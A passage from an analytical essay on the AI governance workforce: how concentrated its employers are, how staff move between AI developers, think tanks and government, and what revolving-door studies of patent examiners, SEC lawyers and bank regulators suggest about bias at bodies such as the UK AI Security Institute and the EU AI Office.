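| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), non-technical staff | 25 | 5% |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | 5% |
| CSET | 20 | 4% |
| Epoch AI, a forecasting group | 20 | 4% |
| Pause AI, a campaign group | 20 | 4% |
| The other 38 | 289 | 59% |

The ten largest organisations have about half the jobs. Two people picked at random from the list would share an employer about 4% of the time, the same as if 25 organisations each had an equal share of the jobs. On these figures, no small group of employers dominates the field.

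The list has large gaps, though. It omits RAND, IAPS, LawAI and Anthropic's policy staff, and its figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are guesses of ten people each. The author set out to count AI safety organisations, so many groups that work on bias, privacy or workers' rights don't appear. Adding a big employer such as RAND would make the field look more concentrated, while adding dozens of small groups would make it look less so.

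The figure for the EU's AI Office also looks low. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Using 140 in the table would double the chance of a shared employer to 8%. But the office also promotes the use of AI, so not all of its staff work on governance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models. Using 71 would make the chance about 5%.

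The estimate for 2022 was 100 non-technical jobs, so the field seems to have grown fivefold in three years. Some of that increase is probably due to better counting, because at the same analysis's growth rate of about 30% a year, 100 jobs would have become only 220. The analysis also shows that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300, which suggests real growth.

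The government bodies are small enough that a few recruits can change their make-up. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, while the US centre had ten people, according to a guess in the 2025 analysis. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in its two enforcement units during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

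### Do people circulate?

Since 2021, 28 of the people discussed here have made 34 moves from one kind of organisation to another. The table includes advisory and board posts as well as full-time jobs, however long the gap between posts. It leaves out moves that show up only as a new affiliation on a paper, moves between organisations of the same kind (such as Lennart Heim's from GovAI to RAND), and people who came from other kinds of company, such as Ian Hogarth.

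| From | To developers | To think tanks and other non-profits | To government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | – | 3 | 3 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 | – | 5 |
| Government | 10 | 2 | – |
| Universities | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The table's ratio of three people leaving governments for developers to every one moving the other way is unreliable because some moves get more coverage than others. A company that hires a former prime minister makes the news, while AISI doesn't name most of its engineers and has more recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than the two in the table. The zero in the bottom row is even less believable, since thousands of AI researchers have left universities for companies. They are missing from the table because reporters and researchers looking for a revolving door had no reason to write about them.

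The table gives some weak evidence that few people circulate between groups. Only five of the 28 people moved between groups more than once, and only two, Jason Matheny and Dean Ball, returned to a group they had left, both by joining a new think tank after leaving the White House. Most of the others made a single move. However, five years may be too short to see people come back.

The destinations are more concentrated. Of the 17 moves to developers, ten were to Anthropic and five to OpenAI. There are only a few frontier developers to choose from. These two companies' true shares are probably lower, because they get the most attention from people who write about AI policy.

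These counts can't be turned into a rate without a list of everyone who held a certain kind of job, including those who stayed and those who left to teach or retire. Such a list exists for the heads of the UK and US institutes. Five people have left those posts. Oliver Ilott and Adam Beaumont stayed in government, Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic, and it isn't clear what Collin Burns and Chris Fall did next. At least one in five therefore went to a frontier developer, but five is a tiny sample, and heads of institutes attract offers that junior evaluators don't.

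### Rates in other industries

Researchers have systematically tracked staff moves at some older regulators. Bien and Prasad (2016) listed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010, then looked up where they had gone. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, which is 58% of those who left and 27% of all the reviewers. Both figures are correct, so a critic or a defender of the agency could cite whichever supported their case.

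Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs posted online to trace the careers of American banking regulators, and found that more of them left for the private sector when the economy was booming. If the same is true in AI, a departure rate measured in 2025 or 2026, when developers were growing very quickly, would overstate the rate in normal years.

Neither result is a good guide to AISI or the AI Office. The drug reviewers had up to 15 years to change jobs, while AISI has existed for three. The reviewers were also mostly doctors, who could go back to treating patients. Engineers who test language models have fewer employers outside the industry, so a larger share of them could join developers.

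Some turnover at the AI Office is certain. The European Commission (2026) invited applications until 8 September for contract posts there, which initially last one year and can be extended to a maximum of six. Specialists who reach that limit will have to find another kind of post in the EU institutions or leave. Many will have spent those years learning how the Commission examines developers' models.

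### What career data exist

The large career studies cover AI researchers, few of whom work on policy, and they measure moves from universities to industry. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues counted researchers as having moved if they listed a university on one paper and a company on a later one. They found that 8% of 60,701 researchers had moved from academia to industry.

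This method misses anyone who stops publishing after joining a company, and many do. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they kept publishing, by linking publication records to confidential job records held by the US Census Bureau. Three years after moving to industry, researchers were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year than similar people who had moved between universities.

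The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and the start of the 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Both yearly rates are percentages of all researchers in the group, including those who stayed. The flow was mostly one-way, since about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

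The job records also suggest that researchers are gathering at fewer kinds of employer. After 2017, the share of young researchers leaving each year for large, old companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other companies stayed flat. However, Akcigit and colleagues counted a company as old only once it had existed for 20 years. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google moving into that category. OpenAI and Anthropic were far too young to be included, although they now matter more to AI policy than most of the companies that were.

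"Industry" in these records means any employer outside higher education. A professor who left for RAND or a hospital would probably count as having joined industry. The data therefore can't separate companies from think tanks, the distinction that matters most here. The records also end in 2021, before governments began hiring AI researchers in significant numbers.

The study still provides a useful baseline. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in its data worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. A government body that hired from this group at random would get about two-thirds of its recruits from outside universities, many of them from technology companies. Finding former company researchers at AISI is therefore weak evidence of a special relationship with the industry. The evidence would be stronger if nearly all of them came from two or three companies.

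*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which used a newer database of papers, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave universities for industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model in which top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs. That compares two extremes, and the ratio would be much smaller for most pairs of researchers. But it suggests that a government looking for the best-known young researchers will often find that a company has already hired them.

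Another approach is to record events instead of careers. One such history of AI safety contains 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including grants, papers and the founding of new organisations. Its compiler sorted about 115 organisations by type and linked them to the subjects they worked on. Anthropic has the most links in the latest period, which looks like concentration, but 2024 also has the most new organisations of any year. The history doesn't track people, so it can't show whether they move between organisations. It also covers recent years in much more detail than early ones, so some of the apparent growth reflects how the events were collected.

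### Shared papers, money and views

Joint papers form a single connected network containing separate groups, which supports a loose version of the claim about co-authorship. The evidence of shared funding is stronger, because GovAI, CSET and Horizon have all relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. The link is weaker for RAND and the government bodies, which depend mainly on public money.

There is little evidence on whether the experts also think alike. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al.) reports a 2023 GovAI survey of people at developers, universities and civil society organisations about what companies building very advanced AI should do. Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 proposed practices. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders.

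That is a remarkable level of agreement, but GovAI chose whom to ask, and people who thought the subject overblown had little reason to answer. It is also easier to agree that companies should test their models than on what the law should require. For example, Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Sam Altman took opposite sides on licensing that same year.

American think tanks as a whole divide along political lines in their citations. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) studied 2 million policy documents published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. Think tanks with a political leaning cited their own side about five times as often as the other. The ratio was roughly ten to one for left-leaning think tanks and a little more than two to one for right-leaning think tanks.

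Size could explain part of the difference between left and right. If left-leaning think tanks publish more, everyone will cite them more, even without bias. But unequal size can't explain why think tanks on both sides preferred to cite their own. Kim and colleagues also found that left-leaning think tanks had become more insular over the two decades.

Congress showed a similar pattern, with House and Senate committees citing left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. If AI policy follows this pattern, Washington may have two clusters of experts, and lawmakers may switch between them when the majority changes. This is uncertain because the data cover all policy subjects and end before most AI think tanks reached their current size. Documents that cited scientific research were also less divided, and AI governance relies on technical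 research more than many policy areas do.

### Experts from outside the cluster

Many people who influence AI policy have never worked for a developer or held a GovAI or Horizon fellowship. They include AISI's first two directors, who came from the civil service and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The AI Office seems to recruit from a different group again. According to Virkkunen, most staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, a profession with its own conferences, employers and training. The office also fills contract posts through open competition, so outsiders can apply without knowing anyone in AI governance. This doesn't guarantee a varied staff, because former fellows will hear about the vacancies and have relevant experience.

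AI policy expertise also comes from academics and civil society groups. Several of the experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice had ties to GovAI or AISI, but most worked at universities or research institutes. Two of them, Alexander Peukert and Nuria Oliver, led the work on copyright and transparency, which GovAI and its funders have paid less attention to.

AI ethics researchers mostly write with each other and have their own think tanks, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, with an estimated 15 staff each. The field is less clustered if "AI policy expertise" includes these researchers than if it includes only people worried about frontier models.

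The change of US president in 2025 brought in people from elsewhere, such as Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, David Sacks from venture capital and Ball from the Mercatus Center. A past job at Anthropic could now end an appointment within days, as it did for Burns.

The new network had a few ties to the old one. Sihao Huang of Trump's science office had written with GovAI researchers, Ball's think tank has hired a former GovAI fellow, and Horizon has placed fellows with Republicans in Congress. These ties are too few to make the two networks one cluster, but each has people who could get a response from the other.

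## Does the clustering change what regulators do?

Nobody appears to have measured whether evaluators who came from AI developers, or who hope to join one, judge models differently from their colleagues. Other fields have better data, but the results conflict. American patent examiners were more generous to law firms that later hired them, while government securities lawyers who left for specialist law firms had been tougher than their colleagues. For AI, the evidence is mainly expert interviews and a study of who sends evidence to regulators, neither of which covers what regulators decided.

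### Five ways a career could affect a decision

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. At a testing body, such an official might describe flaws in that company's model more mildly than similar flaws in a rival's. The effect should be strongest while the company is hiring, and weak or absent in people who plan to stay in government.

The hope of a later job in industry could also make an official stricter. Developers need people who can find flaws, and an evaluator who finds a serious one has shown them that skill. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis. It predicts that officials who later leave will have been tougher in their work, at least when future employers can see the results.

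A past job at a developer could influence how someone regulates even if they never want to return to industry. After five years there, a person may have absorbed the company's view of which dangers are serious and which precautions are reasonable. This would probably affect which tests an institute chooses more than how it scores them. It could also favour developers in general, so comparing former OpenAI staff with former Google DeepMind staff might not reveal it.

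Contacts are useful because an official who can phone a former colleague at a company may get an answer that a formal request would not. But an official who relies on those calls will probably accept more of what the company says and be slower to publish anything that might end the calls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar problem even without personal ties, because it needs companies' consent to test their models.

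Knowing how models are made could also make people better examiners. They would find more real flaws than their colleagues, perhaps especially in a former employer's models, because they know where its engineers cut corners.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, then used lists of registered practitioners to see which examiners had left for law firms. These firms file applications for inventors, so examiners regularly rule on applications from possible employers. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, which stops examiners from picking easy cases from firms they like.

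Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure accounts for some examiners being more generous than others and some firms getting more patents from every examiner.

An examiner and a firm might still have suited each other for some innocent reason, but three further results point towards career hopes:

- The examiners were also more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. Grant rates there were 6.2% to 11% higher.
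- The preference for future employers was stronger in years when firms were hiring more examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near the places where they had studied, while those who stayed at the patent office did not.

The leniency seems to have let weaker patents through. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone struck a deal, because an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures. They also warn against concluding that governments should ban such moves. A ban could deter talented recruits, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them.

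### Securities lawyers

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, the prospect of a private job seems to have had nearly the opposite effect. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

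Lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28% higher in cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this work than in cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the ranking. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. These firms apparently want lawyers who know how to win SEC cases.

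However, on some measures, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, where the SEC's senior officials were based, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. In those situations, employers may have valued contacts more and a reputation for toughness less.

The researchers also looked at people who had moved the other way, which is closer to the worry about AISI's recruits. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, those who had come from private law firms got much the same results as the other lawyers. This supports neither the idea that recruits bring an industry's sympathies with them nor the idea that they make better enforcers. But these lawyers had worked for law firms, not for the companies the SEC was accusing, so the comparison is a weak test of either idea.

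A larger gap is that the study covers only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might do best by never bringing a case, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of investigations it dropped. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) accepted the findings. But he said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* adds that the revolving door's subtle effects may be hard to measure with this kind of counting.

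The patent and securities results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. The patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while the securities study compared lawyers with each other. Someone could be tougher than most colleagues and still favour a future employer. Elisabeth Kempf's study of credit-rating analysts, which Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, found roughly this combination. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but as a group, those who made such moves were more accurate than other analysts.

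### Bank regulators and lobbyists

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who traced banking regulators' careers through online CVs, also compared departures with enforcement across American states and over time. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks had been rewarding leniency. Banks under pressure probably needed people who understood the rules. However, the study tracked flows of staff, not individual decisions, so it can't show whether a particular regulator went easy on a particular bank. It also gives no estimate of leniency to compare with the patent figures.

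The clearest evidence that contacts are valuable comes from lobbying. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator brought in 24% less revenue. They still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But the study measured what clients paid, and they may not always have got what they wanted.

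There is less evidence on shared assumptions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that conclusions about the revolving door differ by agency, and cites research arguing that the practice may expose the SEC to cultural biases through its division heads.

### Which result fits AI?

The answer probably depends on the job. A patent examiner has wide discretion, and the law firm sees the examiner's name on the decision. AISI's evaluators can't approve or block a model, so they have less to offer a future employer. If they join a developer's safety team, they may do much the same work, and a record of finding serious flaws would help them get the job. For them, the securities study may be the better guide.

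Officials at the EU's AI Office who interpret the law or recommend fines are more like patent examiners, because a company gains directly from a lenient decision and may have less use afterwards for an official's skill at finding fault.

AI also has fewer employers than either field. A patent examiner who annoyed one law firm could apply to dozens of others, but an evaluator who wants to work on the most capable models has only a handful of developers to choose from, so upsetting one would hurt their job prospects more. The developers have also been hiring quickly, and patent examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring.

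### What experts say about AI

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

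| Route | What it means | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and public hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they regard as experts or as important | 7 |
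| Media capture | Influencing journalists | 7 |
| Revolving door | Moves between government and industry | Fewer than 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, gifts and favours | 4 |

Some of the experts thought the revolving door was already pervasive in Congress, while others said it was not yet a major issue. Several expected it to grow once AI rules took effect, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to companies.

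Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Any change in his view of regulation came after he left government, so his case is better evidence of what companies gain from former officials than of bias in office.

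None of the interviewees suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars think financial regulators did with banks. This is mildly reassuring, but none of them is listed as working for a regulator or testing body, and AISI was only a few months old at the time.

These counts don't measure capture. Wei and colleagues say capture has occurred only if a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. An expert who names agenda-setting in an interview hasn't shown that either condition was met. The experts also listed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given policy was harmful. Most of them did not think American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

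The ranking may also reflect what outsiders can see. Lobbyists register and companies publish their policy proposals, but few people would know if a former employee softened a sentence in a test report. The researchers chose interviewees partly through referrals and left out anyone working for a developer, so 15 out of 17 does not mean that 88% of all experts would agree.

Kevin Wei, who led the study, belongs to the network under debate. He was a fellow at RAND at the time, and a few months later he published the paper on infrastructure for AI agents with GovAI researchers. The study's findings are unflattering to industry, so belonging to the network doesn't prevent someone from criticising companies.

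### Who supplies the evidence?

Even if officials depend on companies for information, companies don't dominate the evidence that regulators receive in formal consultations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but in comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

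Thirty-eight commenters, about 5% of the total, made 55% of all citations to commenters' own work. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. An official who reads many of these comments may therefore see the same organisations' research repeatedly, much of it from outside industry.

Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer's most useful contribution might be an unpublished account of how its model failed, which would add nothing to its citation count. The study also leaves out private meetings and phone calls, where personal contacts would matter most.

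Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation. Even a mention of a comment in an agency's final document would be weak evidence of influence. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

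### The case against recruiting from developers

A serious criticism of the clustering is that an institute could mark every test honestly and still run the wrong tests, because its staff all formed their priorities in the same few places. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on AI that generates text and images had drawn attention away from AI in policing, surveillance and the military. Another interviewee feared that technical debates push out civil society groups with a stake in the result. The split between safety and ethics researchers makes the criticism more plausible, since an institute that recruits through one group's contacts may hear little from the other.

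*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. If this is right, the few people who move into testing bodies are a small part of the problem.

AISI's remit fits the critics' description. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers made that decision, and they had their own reasons to prefer national security, so replacing every former OpenAI employee at AISI would not have put bias back in its remit.

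A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. A critic would see industry's assumptions entering Congress with the experts, while a defender would say the experts had spotted proposals that wouldn't work. Settling the disagreement would require examining the proposals the office dropped, not just counting job moves.

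### The case for recruiting from developers

The defenders mainly argue that without recruits from developers, the new institutes would have struggled to test advanced models and would have had to rely more on the companies' own accounts. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend building technical expertise inside government to protect against capture, and warn that limits on job moves must be balanced against the need for expertise.

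Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how agencies that lack the expertise to regulate a new technology turn for guidance to the industry they are supposed to regulate, where firms have their own interests in the answer. He concludes that legislators should mostly avoid laws written for particular technologies. Someone who wants such laws could agree with him about the problem but conclude that governments should hire the experts, who would then at least work for the public.

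Keeping developers' former staff out would not make a regulator neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he worked for the White House and OpenAI, argues that capture can happen without corruption and that many other groups would try to sway a central AI regulator. AI might threaten the incomes of teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, for example. That is a good reason to watch other interests too, but it doesn't reduce developers' influence.

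Defenders can also point out that, by late 2025, AISI had reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It tests models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where some of its senior staff used to work, so loyalty to old employers has not stopped it from publishing bad news about them.

This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but subtler bias is still possible. A finding that applies to every system doesn't show whether evaluators treated one company more gently than another. Outsiders also can't see which tests AISI chose not to run, which results it left out, or what wording it changed after a company read the draft. And evaluators can find ways around safeguards while agreeing with developers about which dangers matter, since developers pay their own staff to look for the same weaknesses.

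### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A testing body could examine this directly by using the patent study's main idea. It would give its evaluators the same records of flaws in several developers' models and ask them to rate the seriousness of each flaw from 1 to 10.

Suppose former OpenAI staff rate the severity of OpenAI's flaws at 5 on average and Google DeepMind's at 7, while colleagues who have worked for neither company rate the same flaws at 6 and 7. The gap is two points for the former OpenAI staff and one point for their colleagues. The colleagues' one-point gap may exist because OpenAI's flaws really are milder, but the extra point in the former staff's ratings suggests leniency.

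The institute could then hide the developers' names from a random half of the evaluators. If the extra point disappeared, the name probably caused it, through loyalty or hopes of a job. If it remained, former staff might know a good reason why those flaws were less serious than they looked, or might have recognised the model from its style.

Separating all five explanations would take some additions.

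| Explanation | What to add | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leniency for a future job | A record of where evaluators later apply | Milder ratings for those companies, mainly while they are hiring |
| Strictness to show skill | Names on some reports but not others | People who later leave report more flaws when their names appear |
| Shared assumptions | A choice of ten tests from a list of 50 | Former staff of different developers choose similar tests, and other evaluators choose different ones |
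| Dependence on contacts | Permission for some evaluators to consult the company | Ratings soften after the conversation, even when the company supplies no new evidence |
| Better scrutiny | Flaws planted in a model beforehand | Former developer staff find more of them |

The main difficulty would be the small sample, since AISI may have only a handful of staff from any one developer. Asking each of them to rate 200 flaws would measure those individuals precisely but wouldn't show whether the next recruit would behave the same way. Several countries' institutes could pool their results, but they would first have to agree on which confidential records to share.

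Evaluators who knew the purpose of the experiment would also try harder than usual to be impartial. An institute could partly avoid this by analysing ratings that staff had already given in their normal work. But it would lose the benefit of random assignment, and managers may already keep staff from evaluating their former employers' models.
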